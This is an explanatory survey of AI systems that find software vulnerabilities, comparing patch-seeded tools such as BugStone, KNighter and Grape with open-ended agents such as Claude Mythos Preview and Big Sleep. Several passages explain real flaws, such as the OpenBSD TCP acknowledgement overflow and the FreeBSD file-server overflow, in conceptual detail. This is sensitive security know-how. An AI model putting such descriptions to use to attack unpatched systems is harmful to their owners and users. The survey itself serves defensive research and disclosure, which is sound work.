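### A model that judges each place

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, describe BugStone, an IBM Research system that they tried on the Linux kernel. It works in five steps:

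1. BugStone takes the commit that fixed a bug, strips out clutter such as web addresses, and adds the full text of the function that the commit changed.
2. A language model condenses this into a short rule about how to use a particular function or piece of code.
3. A simple static analyzer lists every place in the program that uses it, and copies out the whole function around each one.
4. The model reads the rule together with one of these places at a time, and decides whether the code breaks the rule.
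5. People review the places that the model flagged.

One of the seeds is a February 2016 fix to a driver for network hardware. The driver called create_singlethread_workqueue, which sets up a queue of background tasks. If the machine is short of memory, the call fails and returns a null pointer, and a driver that uses this pointer will crash. BugStone's rule was that callers must check the returned value before using it. The analyzer found 197 calls to this function in the kernel, and the model flagged 10 of them. On review, four of the 10 broke the rule, and three of those had the same kind of bug as the seed.

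Six of the ten flags were wrong, but the reviewers had to read only ten functions instead of 197. Kernel developers had already fixed this omission 16 times in different drivers. Wu and colleagues attribute the repetition to how large projects divide work. Each maintainer looks after one part of the kernel, and someone who reports a crash in one driver has little reason to check the others.

Some functions are also easy to misuse. The power-management function pm_runtime_get_sync adds one to a reference count even when it fails, whereas most such functions add one only if they succeed. Programmers often forget to undo the addition after a failure. An earlier study that Wu and colleagues cite traced more than ninety bugs to this function, which the kernel calls in only a few hundred places.

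### How much the rule helps

To measure accuracy, Wu and colleagues collected 1,910 kernel patches by people who had published academic studies of kernel bugs. They sorted 850 of them into 80 recurring patterns, set aside one patch per pattern as the seed, and used the other 770 as tests. Each test paired the versions of a function from before and after its fix. The model got a pair right only if it labeled the old version buggy and the new one safe, so random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

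| What the model received with the function | Llama 4, pairs right | o4-mini, pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.3% | 37.3% |
| The seed patch | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| A rule derived from the seed patch | 79.1% | 83.1% |
| The rule and the patch | 77.0% | 84.1% |

When Llama 4 was given the rule, 92.2% of its flags were correct (precision), and it caught 85.8% of the violations (recall). When given only the function, it did worse than guessing because it flagged most functions whether or not they were buggy. It flagged 83% of the buggy versions and, judging by its precision, about 72% of the fixed ones.

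The seed made a large difference, but the top row understates what a model can do without one. The models were from 2025 and saw a single function, with no tools. A function without the bug being tested for may also contain a different one, and the test would have counted a report of that bug as a false alarm.

The rule alone worked better than the patch alone for both models. A patch contains details unrelated to the mistake, and including it made the prompt about 2.6 times as long. A seed seems to help most once a person or a model has worked out the general mistake.

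The remaining errors had a few common causes. When asked whether code releases memory after a failure, the model sometimes wrongly flagged a failure that happens before the code has allocated any memory. It also confused functions with similar names, such as clk_prepare and clk_prepare_enable. Most of the violations it missed were in long functions that can fail at several points, where it checked some of those points and overlooked others.

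### The scan of the Linux kernel

Wu and colleagues then applied 135 rules to the whole kernel. They extracted 119 of these while reviewing the 1,910 patches. To find the other 16, they had a model summarize over a million kernel patches, used software to group the summaries, and picked out useful rules by hand. Of the 135 rules, 111 follow one of two templates, which require code to check whether a function failed or to release what the function allocated if a later step fails.

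The analyzer found 148,664 places to examine, and Llama 4 flagged 22,568 of them as violations. Wu and colleagues checked a random sample of 400 flagged places and confirmed 246, or 61.5%. At that rate, nearly 14,000 of the flagged places would be real violations. Precision was bound to be lower than the 92.2% measured in the labelled test, because that test was built so that half of its functions broke a rule, and most kernel code doesn't break one.

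A confirmed violation isn't necessarily a vulnerability, or even a bug. Of the 246 confirmed violations, 22 could make the kernel follow an invalid pointer, 80 could leak memory or other resources, and 85 were type errors, such as storing a number in a variable too small for it. The other 59 were miscellaneous, and some only made the code slower. One of the rules is about which function to use for delays under 20 milliseconds.

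Surrounding code can also make a violation harmless. The function init_urbs breaks a rule by not releasing its memory when it fails, but the functions that call it release that memory. Code that runs when a module starts often ignores errors on purpose. Maintainers told the researchers that failures at this stage are unlikely and that the module would just exit.

Even if the bug is real, an attacker needs a way to trigger it. To exploit a missing check on create_singlethread_workqueue, the attacker would have to make the kernel run out of memory just as a driver sets up its queue, and would probably crash the machine rather than gain control of it. Some maintainers accept fixes only for problems that somebody can trigger in a running system.

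Wu and colleagues' conclusion describes all 246 violations as previously unreported, but they found that people had already discussed several of those in the sample without merging a fix. The 246 is best read as a count of what the researchers judged to be broken coding rules. Nobody knows how many are exploitable, but it is probably a small share.

### A model that writes the search program

*KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write checkers for the Clang Static Analyzer, which follows the possible paths through code and tracks what each variable might hold. A checker is a plug-in that watches for particular events along those paths.

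One of their seeds fixed a driver that used memory from devm_kzalloc without checking whether the allocation had succeeded. From a patch like this, KNighter produces a checker as follows:

1. A model reads the patch and the whole changed function, and describes the bug pattern.
2. It writes a plan for detecting the pattern, and then the checker itself. A separate agent repairs any errors that stop the checker from compiling.
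3. KNighter runs the checker on the affected files from before and after the patch. The checker is valid only if it gives fewer warnings afterwards.
4. KNighter runs each valid checker on the whole kernel. If there are many warnings, a model inspects five of them, and if more than one is false, another agent revises the checker, up to three times.

The checker for devm_kzalloc records each pointer the function returns. It marks the pointer as safe once the code has tested it for null, and warns if the code uses a pointer that is still unmarked. The original version gave a false alarm on a driver that did test the pointer but wrapped the test in "unlikely", a hint to the compiler that the condition is rare. The revised version accepts such tests. It found three new bugs, although developers had been fixing this mistake one case at a time since at least 2017.

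KNighter produced 39 valid checkers from 61 patches, and 37 of them gave few enough false alarms to be useful. Sixteen of the 37 found nothing. A model filtered the warnings from the rest, leaving 90, and the researchers judged 61 of these to be real bugs, so 32.2% were false. The filtering was necessary because most unfiltered warnings were false: in a sample of 79 from the valid checkers, only seven were real. The model kept all seven but also let through 22 false ones, so the lower false-alarm rate of 32.2% seems to depend on revising the checkers as well.

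KNighter found 92 new kernel bugs in all, including some from another 100 patches for null-pointer errors, the type it was best at finding. Developers confirmed 77 of them and fixed 57, and 16 received CVE numbers. The bugs had been in the code for 4.3 years on average. Smatch, an analyzer people wrote specifically for the kernel, detected none of the real bugs, largely because it has no record that functions such as devm_kzalloc can return null.

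*QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with CodeQL, which turns a program into a database that people can query. A typical security query traces untrusted data from where it enters the program to a dangerous operation, and reports any path that lacks a safety step. For a flaw in the Java project local-s3, QLCoder wrote a query that follows the body of a web request into an XML parser. The query reports the path unless the code has turned off a parser feature that lets a document load outside resources.

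Wang and colleagues gave QLCoder 176 known Java vulnerabilities, each with its description and patch. They counted a query as successful if it found a path through the changed code in the vulnerable version and no such path in the fixed one. QLCoder wrote successful queries for 94 of the vulnerabilities (53.4%). On the 130 vulnerabilities that all the compared tools could handle, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.700. CodeQL's standard queries scored 0.073, and IRIS, an earlier analyzer that also uses a language model, scored 0.048.

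This comparison favors QLCoder and has little bearing on finding variants. QLCoder wrote each query using the patch for the same vulnerability the query then had to find, with up to ten rounds of feedback on the same two versions of the code. The other tools used general queries for a whole class of weakness, and any warning outside the patched code counted against them, even if it pointed to a real bug. The F1 of 0.700 therefore measures how well QLCoder can find a vulnerability it already started from. The evidence that it finds new bugs is much thinner. Wang and colleagues report that one query led to two unknown bugs, in two different projects.

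### Invented names

The most basic failure is a query that doesn't run. CodeQL's query language is much less common than languages such as C or Java and changes between versions, so models tend to use functions that don't exist or that an update has removed. In *DNA* (2026), a paper from the German research centre CISPA, only 12.0% of queries generated with plain prompting compiled.

The DNA system repairs queries in two stages. First, a program with fixed rules corrects the most common mistakes. Then a language server, the kind of software that underlines errors in a code editor, reports the remaining errors, and the model looks up the documentation for the right version of CodeQL. These repairs raised the share of runs that produced a usable query to 44.4%, over 54 runs on 11 vulnerabilities.

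QLCoder also has a language server and a documentation search, and 99.4% of its queries compiled. The gap may be due as much to the target code as to the method. QLCoder worked only on Java, whereas DNA's targets included C programs such as the media software VLC and FFmpeg. These programs rely heavily on macros, shorthand that the compiler expands before it reads the code, and *DNA* identifies macros as a continuing difficulty. In a test on 20 vulnerabilities, QLCoder's success rate was 50%, but it fell to 25% without the language server and to 20% without the documentation.

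DNA produced one notable lead when it started from React2Shell, a critical flaw in the web framework React that let attackers run code on a server without logging in. The query narrowed the search to a few places. The researchers reported one previously unknown candidate, which turned out to be technically valid.

### Checkers that miss the cause

Of KNighter's 273 failed attempts to write a checker, 65 did not compile. Another 207 compiled but did not distinguish the buggy code from the fixed code. Of those, 173 gave no warning about either version, and 34 warned about both.

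*Beyond Compilation Feedback* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because a patch shows what changed but not why the change makes the code safe. Its main example is a display driver for AMD graphics chips. A loop went through an array and could read both the current item and the next one at each step. At the last step there was no next item, so the code could read past the end of the array. The patch stopped the loop one step earlier. KNighter's checker warned whenever code read the next item without an "if" statement guarding the read. The fixed code still did this, but safely, so the checker warned about both versions.

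Their system, SemWeaver, repairs checkers by giving the model information that the analyzer already computes but doesn't normally display, such as the order in which parts of a function can run. In the display driver, the new checker compared the highest position the loop could reach with the size of the array, and warned only about the old version. Repairs that remove false alarms often remove the true one too, so SemWeaver keeps a revision only if the checker starts to catch the old bug, or if it still catches the bug and gives fewer warnings on the fixed code.

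Yi and colleagues tested this on 39 checkers from KNighter's records, all of which initially failed. Twenty-four gave no warning on either version, and 15 warned about both.

| Repair method | Buggy versions flagged, of 39 | Fixed versions flagged, of 39 | Pairs told apart | Warnings on fixed code | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNighter's own | 15 | 13 | 2 | 69 | 0.448 |
| SemWeaver | 23 | 18 | 5 | 123 | 0.575 |
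| SemWeaver without the analyzer's information | 21 | 13 | 8 | 68 | 0.575 |

SemWeaver caught more of the bugs than KNighter's method, but only because it tries to repair checkers that report nothing, which KNighter's method doesn't do. The experiment doesn't show that using the analyzer's information, the paper's main idea, helps overall. Without it, SemWeaver had the same F1, told more pairs apart and gave about half as many warnings on fixed code. One checker produced 73 of the 123 warnings.

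The researchers also read the warnings for the cases where the two versions of SemWeaver differed. The analyzer's information appeared to help in six, but in two of those, none of the remaining warnings was about the original bug. In another check, they rewrote the conditions in three kernel functions without changing what the code did, and one checker stopped detecting the bug. That is a bad sign for variant analysis, since a variant's code is rarely identical to its seed's. In the experiment, the researchers ran each checker only on code related to its own patch and did not look for new bugs.

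### A person who marks up the bug report

Zheng and colleagues, whose study of Chromium's variants supplied the figures on how common they are, also built a search tool called Grape. It leaves the job of understanding the bug to a person, who marks four things in the report:

- The context is the function that contains the bug. In the PDF list-box bug, this is the function that saves the list box's data.
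- The assumption is what the developer took for granted, in this case that the list box exists throughout.
- The violation is the step that can break the assumption. Here the function sets the selected option, which can run a script in the PDF that destroys the list box.
- The abuse is the step that then does the damage, when the function reads from the list box again.

Different combinations of these find different kinds of variant. Grape finds copies of the bug by searching for the violation followed by the abuse. It finds bugs in sibling code by looking at the matching function in related classes, such as the one for check boxes. Searching for the violation alone finds other code that makes the same dangerous call. Searching for calls to the function that saves the list box finds code further up the call chain, where the list box may also have vanished.

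A first-year PhD student took about five minutes to mark up a report. Grape then matches text patterns using a tool called Semgrep, which does not need to compile the program. Grape ran all its patterns over Chromium in 12 minutes on a desktop computer. It found 24 new bugs in Chromium and other software, which earned the researchers $17,500 in bounties.

One was the integer overflow that Chromium's developers and outside researchers had missed during their month-long search in 2024. In an earlier, related bug, CVE-2024-8636, the code checked for overflow when adding up a series of numbers but not when multiplying the total. In the new bug, the code checked the multiplication but not the additions.

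When Grape searched only for violations, 85.1% of its 201 results were false. When it also required an abuse, 56 results were left, and 46.4% of those were false. Requiring an abuse removed results for only three of the six patterns. For the other three, the researchers had already written precise descriptions of the violation.

Zheng and colleagues also report that Grape recovered every variant they knew of on Chromium's bug tracker. However, they designed Grape's categories around variants from that tracker, which makes this result weaker evidence of its accuracy.

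### How the designs compare

| | BugStone | KNighter | Grape |
|---|---|---|---|
| What turns the seed into a rule | A model, with some selection by people | A model | A person |
| What does the searching | A model, one place at a time | A checker | A pattern-matching tool |
| False reports | 38.5% of 400 | 32.2% of 90 | 46.4% of 56 |
| Who confirmed the new bugs | The researchers | Kernel developers, for 77 of 92 | Mostly Google and Microsoft |

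KNighter and BugStone have similar rates of false reports, but the rates were measured at different stages. KNighter's was measured after a model had discarded most of the warnings, while BugStone's comes from a single pass. QLCoder and DNA have no comparable rate because neither reports a count of new bugs from a large search.

A model that reads the code can handle more variation in how developers write it. BugStone's model can recognize a missing check or clean-up step in code that looks nothing like the seed, whereas one of KNighter's checkers initially mishandled code containing the word "unlikely". Both systems still tie nearly every rule to a named function. Yang and colleagues did this deliberately in KNighter, choosing a narrow rule about devm_kzalloc over a broad one about every function that can return null, because a model is more likely to implement the narrow rule correctly.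 Grape can find bugs that are less similar to the seed, but only because a person decides which part of the bug to generalize.

Cost used to be a strong argument for writing checkers. Writing a checker with KNighter cost about $0.24, and writing a query with QLCoder cost $2.90 and took about an hour. The checker or query can then run repeatedly without a model. KNighter also first needed about 40 hours of expert work to prepare three examples for the model to imitate. Yang and colleagues thought having a model read the kernel directly would be prohibitively expensive, since the function devm_kzalloc alone appears over 7,000 times. Later the same year, BugStone's model read about twenty times as many places, using about 216 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

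Checkers still have the advantage that a project can run them on every new commit. This would be useful for a bug like the one in Safari that returned during a code clean-up.

The biggest weakness these systems all share is how they confirm a result. Testing a checker on code from before and after the patch shows that it can recognize the seed, but not that its other warnings are right. None of the systems routinely runs the program to prove that an attacker can reach the bug, whereas Naptime required a crash. People have to read each report, and sometimes that isn't enough. Google's ChromeOS team downgraded two of Grape's findings from vulnerabilities to ordinary bugs because they came without a working demonstration. Reproducing the overflow that the manual search had missed took weeks of running time, even with a test the developers had built.

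### Variants that neither design reaches

These systems mostly can't find mistakes that depend on several functions or threads. BugStone's model is given one function at a time, so it can't find a use-after-free in which one function releases the memory and another uses it. KNighter failed to produce a valid checker for four of its seven use-after-free patches and three of its five buffer-overflow patches. Yang and colleagues say this is because it is hard to work out exact sizes without running the code, and to analyze programs that do several things at once. KNighter did find one new use-after-free, in a network driver, but the release and the later use were in the same function.

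CodeQL queries can follow data across many files, so QLCoder avoids some of these limits. It did best on flaws where untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation. It succeeded on 31 of 48 flaws that let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, but on only one of four authentication flaws, which often have no suspicious flow of data to trace.

Many patches don't yield a rule. Wu and colleagues reviewed 1,910 kernel patches and set aside 1,021, more than half, as outside BugStone's scope. These included patches that fixed badly designed concurrency, fixed faults spread over several functions, or changed what the code was supposed to do.

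Incomplete fixes cause a different problem. QLCoder accepts a query only if it reports nothing in the patched code, which assumes that the patch is correct. The first FreeType patch left the code vulnerable, so a test like QLCoder's would have rejected a query that correctly continued to report that code. KNighter requires only that there be fewer warnings after the patch, but it too treats the patched code as the example of what is safe.

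A search for code that breaks a rule also misses any bug that doesn't break it. A rule drawn from Big Sleep's seed would probably have been about how SQLite's planner passes on conditions, and generate_series would not have broken it. The agent found the bug in generate_series because it could try things that its original theory didn't predict.

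## What do AI agents do when no known bug is given to them?

Systems that turn a patch into a rule need someone to supply the patch. During 2026, Anthropic reported hundreds and then thousands of new vulnerabilities found by agents that had been given little more than a program and a request to find something wrong with it. This is open-ended discovery in terms of what people gave the agents, but an agent that can read a project's commit history can choose a known bug to start from, as one did in a case that Anthropic describes step by step.

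### Claude Opus 4.6

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that the model had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, some of them in projects that people had been fuzzing for years. They had put the model in a virtual machine with the latest version of a project, ordinary command-line utilities, and tools such as debuggers and fuzzers. They did not tell it how to use the tools or build a harness with specialized knowledge of bug hunting, because they wanted to see what it could do "out of the box".

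The team concentrated on memory corruption, which is easy to confirm because the program crashes or AddressSanitizer catches the illegal access. The model then critiqued, deduplicated and ranked its own crashes, and human researchers checked each vulnerability before reporting it. So the bugs are real, although the severity ratings are Anthropic's own. Two weeks later, Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, tracked down the fixes for the three bugs the team had described publicly. None seemed to have a CVE number, and two of the fixes had not yet been released. Malcolm could not tell whether this meant the maintainers thought the bugs less important than Anthropic did.

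The three bugs are worth comparing because the agent reached them in different ways.

Ghostscript is a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. The agent first tried fuzzing it, then reading the code, but neither worked. It then turned to the Git commit history and quickly found a commit that looked relevant to security. It worked out what the commit had changed and searched for other calls to the same function, where the developers might have left a similar mistake. It found one and proved it by building a file that crashed Ghostscript.

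This is variant analysis, and the procedure is much the same as BugStone's. Based on the published account, the bug would meet even the strict definition that Zheng and colleagues use. It is a much clearer variant than the 2024 SQLite bug, although Anthropic's team had not given the agent a commit or asked it to find related issues.

OpenSC is a utility for handling smart-card data. The agent again tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and both failed. It then searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse, and found several calls to strcat in a row. This C function appends one string to another without checking that the result fits, so the programmer has to check, and here the check was inadequate. Fuzzers had rarely run this code because the program reaches it only when many conditions hold.

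The agent that searched OpenSC had no previously fixed bug to use as a seed, so it relied on general knowledge that strcat is dangerous. If sharing a code pattern with thousands of known bugs made an unsafe strcat a variant of them, almost every buffer overflow would be a variant and the word would be useless. Still, the agent's general knowledge narrowed a large program to a few suspicious lines, which is part of what a seed does. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues more broadly that a leading model already contains the whole library of documented bug classes before it sees any of the target's code. Without a seed, though, an agent lacks information about where this particular program has gone wrong before.

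CGIF is a library for GIF images, which use a compression method called LZW. LZW builds a table of sequences that have already appeared in the data, so that it can replace repeats with short codes. CGIF's code relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original, which is nearly always true. The agent recognized that the table has a fixed size and that LZW adds an extra "clear" code to the output when the table is full. By choosing data that fills the table, the agent could make the compressed version larger than the original and overrun the memory set aside for it.

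A fuzzer could run every line and branch of CGIF and still miss this bug, because it appears only after a particular sequence of operations. Of the three, this is the best example of open-ended discovery, with no sign of a past fix. However, Carlini and colleagues say they were surprised by how the agent proved the bug, not how it found it, and they tell much less about the finding. The agent's knowledge of LZW clearly mattered for building the crashing input, but it is less clear what first led the agent to doubt CGIF's assumption.

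The Ghostscript run also complicates the usual way of telling the two tasks apart, which is to check what the searcher was given at the start. That check is enough when the searcher sees nothing else. When an agent has the commit history on disk, we also need to know what it read before it found the bug.

It may also matter that the agent looked for a past fix only after its other approaches had failed, as one would expect if a seed makes the job easier. But this was a single run, and nobody has published how often agents in the same position succeeded without looking for a past fix.

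Shostack, in *Vulnerability Finding*, was less impressed by the choice of programs. He called targets like Ghostscript "semi-hard", since Anthropic had disclosed nothing in Chrome or OpenSSH and one of its examples involved an old string function well known to be unsafe. He added that the result is still important because most software is no harder than this. His point about Chrome and OpenSSH was soon out of date.

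### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it initially gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prompted the model with a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The agent worked in a container that held the program and its source code and had no internet access. It read the code, guessed where a vulnerability might be, ran the program to check, and finished with either a bug report and a working demonstration or a statement that it had found nothing.

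The researchers ran many agents at once and asked each to concentrate on a different file, so they would not all find the same bug. To decide which files to examine first, the model rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that interprets raw data from the internet would get a 5. At the end, another agent read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important.

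Each agent therefore got a hint about where to look, but the hint came from the model, not from a person or a past bug. The system as a whole received only the software. The description of the set-up leaves out whether the source code came with its commit history, which matters for the comparison with Ghostscript.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports by hand and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model had. The team also compared models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, running each model once from each of some 7,000 entry points. They graded the worst crash in each run from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6's highest grade was a single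 3, while Mythos Preview reached 5 on ten fully patched targets.

Of the bugs that the team could describe, the oldest was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. It concerns TCP, the protocol that gets data across the internet intact. A receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of data, so that the sender repeats only what went missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of the "holes", the ranges that it has sent and the other side has not yet acknowledged. The flaw takes several steps:

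1. When an acknowledgement arrives, the code checks that the end of the range is plausible but does not check the start. On its own this is usually harmless.
2. If one acknowledgement removes the only hole in the list and also adds a new one after it, the code writes through a null pointer and the machine crashes.
3. This should be impossible, because the start of the range would have to lie below the hole and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far.
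4. OpenBSD compares positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, which gives the wrong answer if they are about two billion apart. Because nothing checks the start, an attacker can place it that far away, and both comparisons then come out true.

An AI agent found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone who could connect to a machine over TCP crash it. The flaw involved integer overflow, one of the best-documented classes of bug, but nothing in the account links it to an earlier fix. To find it, the agent had to connect a missing check that looked harmless to a crash that looked unreachable.

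The team's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The team's second example, a bug in the video library FFmpeg, has a history like the Safari bug's. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each part of the picture. The table starts out filled with 65,535, meaning "no owner yet", but the slice counter can also reach 65,535. A frame with 65,536 slices therefore makes the decoder treat a nonexistent neighboring area as real and write outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the code made it a vulnerability. An agent that studied the 2010 commit would have had a useful lead, but Carlini and colleagues do not mention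 the agent doing so.

A third bug, in FreeBSD's file-sharing server, was simpler. The server copied up to 400 bytes from a network packet into a space with room for 96, which let an attacker anywhere on the internet take over the machine. The bug had gone unnoticed for 17 years. The agent scanned hundreds of files in the FreeBSD kernel over several hours, found the bug, and wrote a complete attack without help. Carlini and colleagues conclude that models can search practically every important file, including ones that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

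This suggests that agents can do without a seed partly because they are cheap to run, as well as because they are better at reading code. A seed is valuable because it saves the searcher from looking everywhere, but looking everywhere is affordable when a run costs a few tens of dollars.

A program with a logic bug runs normally but breaks its own rules, so there is no crash to confirm the bug. Mythos Preview also found logic bugs, including ways to log in without a password. In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

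### How many finds began from a past fix

No one seems to have published the share of these vulnerabilities that agents found by starting from an earlier fix. Opus 4.6 started from a fix in one of its three cases, Ghostscript, but Carlini, Lucas and colleagues chose the cases to show what models can do that other tools can't, so the three cases are not a basis for estimating the share. However, their list of the ways Opus 4.6 found bugs begins with looking at past fixes, which suggests that Ghostscript was not the only example.

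The accounts of Mythos Preview's finds describe in detail how each bug works but include little about the order in which the agent discovered things. They establish that people gave the agent no known bug to start from, but it could have found one itself. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues argue that a newly discovered zero-day must be a genuine find because the bug cannot have been in the training data. That is true of the bug itself, but the fix for a closely related bug may well have been in the training data, and an agent that remembered that fix could find a variant without opening the commit history.

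The number of finds has kept growing. By October 2026, six months of scanning had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased model had built. One took over Chrome after a single click, and another took over a Linux machine without any clicks. Anthropic presumably has logs of many of these runs and could count how often an agent read an old fix before finding a bug.

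A bug's age is a poor substitute for such a count. Mozilla fixed 271 security bugs in Firefox 150 that it had found with Mythos Preview, and the examples in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* include a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old one. Their ages don't show that no known bug could have led to them, because the Chromium variants that Zheng and colleagues studied also survived for years despite the published fix for a related bug.

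Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how sudden the change was. Only a few months earlier, most AI-written security reports sent to open-source projects had sounded plausible but were wrong, and they wasted maintainers' time.

Google gives its bug-finding agent access to Chrome's past bugs. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team built a new agent harness early in the year, and one of its first finds was a 13-year-old flaw that let a compromised web page process trick the browser into reading local files. The harness found this flaw before the team added a knowledge base containing every CVE previously identified in Chrome and the browser's entire Git history. With the knowledge base, nobody has to choose a seed, because the agent can look up every past fix. A bug it finds could be a variant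 of one past bug, could come from combining hints from several, or could be unrelated to any of them.

### Big Sleep's daily review of V8

Big Sleep's job has changed since 2024. Since April 2026, it has automatically reviewed new commits to V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly. Once a day, it reads the new code and writes a test for any suspected bug. Google also continuously runs Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed to test engines like V8 by generating JavaScript programs. Fuzzilli usually starts on new code within a few hours.

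*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the bugs that the two systems reported between April and September, and which system did better depends on the measure used.

| Reports, April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 441 | 316 |
| Bugs labeled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep's total includes many configuration problems with little effect on security. Fuzzilli's includes duplicates that the reporting system missed, because the same bug can crash the program in slightly different ways. Groß counts a vulnerability as actionable if nobody marked it as a duplicate or as intended behavior and developers made at least one change to fix it. He calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep.

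Only 25% of the reported vulnerabilities overlapped. Groß thinks this method tends to underestimate the overlap, and one likely reason is that once developers fix a bug that one system found, the other can no longer report it. So he also ran experiments to see which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both approaches could find, and there the overlap was about 60%. On either figure, a large share of the bugs could be found by only one of the two, and Groß recommends using both. He does not compare their costs, because nobody has tuned either system to find bugs cheaply.

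This is a big improvement on 2024, when the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably do at least as well as the team's agent. Fuzzilli is such a fuzzer, and V8 is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs.

But it is not evidence about variant analysis, even though the agent starts from a commit in both cases. A security fix proves that somebody made a particular mistake, and its diff shows the code with and without it, so the agent can look for the same mistake elsewhere. An ordinary new commit gives the agent a place to look, but usually nothing is wrong there, and the agent has to work out whether anything is and, if so, what.

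The bugs are also in different places. An agent reviewing a commit looks for a bug in the new lines or in how they interact with the code around them, while a variant is somewhere else and may be years old. New code also attracts bug hunters because hardly anyone has tested it yet.

Daily review is closer to open-ended discovery on a small piece of code. The agent needs just as much judgment about what counts as a bug, but it avoids most of the difficulty of choosing where to look in a program as large as V8. The 45 vulnerabilities are therefore weak evidence of how well Big Sleep would do on V8's older code without a commit to direct it.

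### A search for a known bug that found another

In May 2025, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan was testing whether a model could find a bug he already knew about when it reported a similar bug that was new to him. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes the experiment in enough detail to show how much the known bug contributed.

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file server for the SMB protocol, and had found a use-after-free by hand (CVE-2025-37778). The server keeps a record of the user for each session. When a client with a valid session logs in again through the Kerberos authentication system, the server frees this record. This is safe only if the next step replaces the record or nothing uses it again, and an attacker can make both conditions fail.

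He used this bug to test o3, an OpenAI model, without giving it any tools. The prompt contained the code that handles a login and the functions it calls, about 3,300 lines in all, with a short explanation of ksmbd. He asked the model to look for use-after-free bugs and to report nothing rather than guess, but did not mention that there was a known bug. In 100 runs, o3 found the bug in eight, reported no bug in 66, and made 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in three runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none.

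Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of the server's commands at once, about 12,000 lines, and ran it another 100 times. It found the Kerberos bug only once. But it also reported a use-after-free in the code for logging off. This bug was new to Heelan and became CVE-2025-37899.

This bug involves the same user record. SMB lets two connections share one session. When a client logs off on the first connection, the server waits only for that connection's requests to finish before freeing the record, so a thread handling the second connection may still be using it. Heelan believed this was the first public case of a language model finding a vulnerability of this kind, which depends on how several connections behave at the same time. Most of the patch-based systems cannot find such bugs.

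The two bugs are related, since both free the same record while other code can still use it. In the wider usage, the second is a variant of the first. But o3 was not doing variant analysis, because its prompt did not describe the first bug. A commenter on Heelan's post found it unsurprising that the new bug resembled the one in the test, and the commenter has a point. Heelan chose ksmbd because he had already found bugs there, he chose which code to include, and he told the model what class of bug to look for. He knew about the first bug when he wrote the prompt, and all three choices reflected what he knew.

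In the Ghostscript case, Anthropic's researchers gave the agent no known bug to start from, and it found a known one itself. Heelan, by contrast, had a known bug and kept it from the model, but still passed on part of what he had learned from it.

The new report also showed Heelan that his proposed fix for the Kerberos bug was incomplete. His fix added a line that cleared the pointer to the user record after freeing it. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another thread can use the record in the short interval before the pointer is cleared. When Heelan reread o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos bug, he found that some contained the same mistake, while others included a warning that clearing the pointer would not be enough. He might have missed this warning in practice, since he put the ratio of useful reports to noise in the larger test at about 1 to 50.

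Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, also found real bugs without setting out to. Its paper *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes how staff were making their tests more realistic when the system found three zero-days in the programs Soft Serve and QuickJS.

Choosing ksmbd as the target was the part of Heelan's experiment that would have been hardest to hand to a model in 2025, but people soon tried to automate that kind of choice. In a talk that October, the security researcher Caleb Gross argued that the bottleneck is often deciding which code to examine. His tool Slice could rediscover a use-after-free from Heelan's post for about $3 a run, once it had given a model the right pieces of code. To choose targets, he had a model repeatedly compare items in small batches until the same ones kept ranking highest. When he applied this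 method to some 3,000 parts of the Linux kernel, ksmbd ranked among the most promising. Gross judged the ranking by whether it matched what an expert would pick, and he noted that ksmbd had attracted a lot of research over the previous year. The model may have ranked it highly because of how the code works, or because its training data covered bugs already found there.

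## Does finding variants show that a model can find bugs with no lead?

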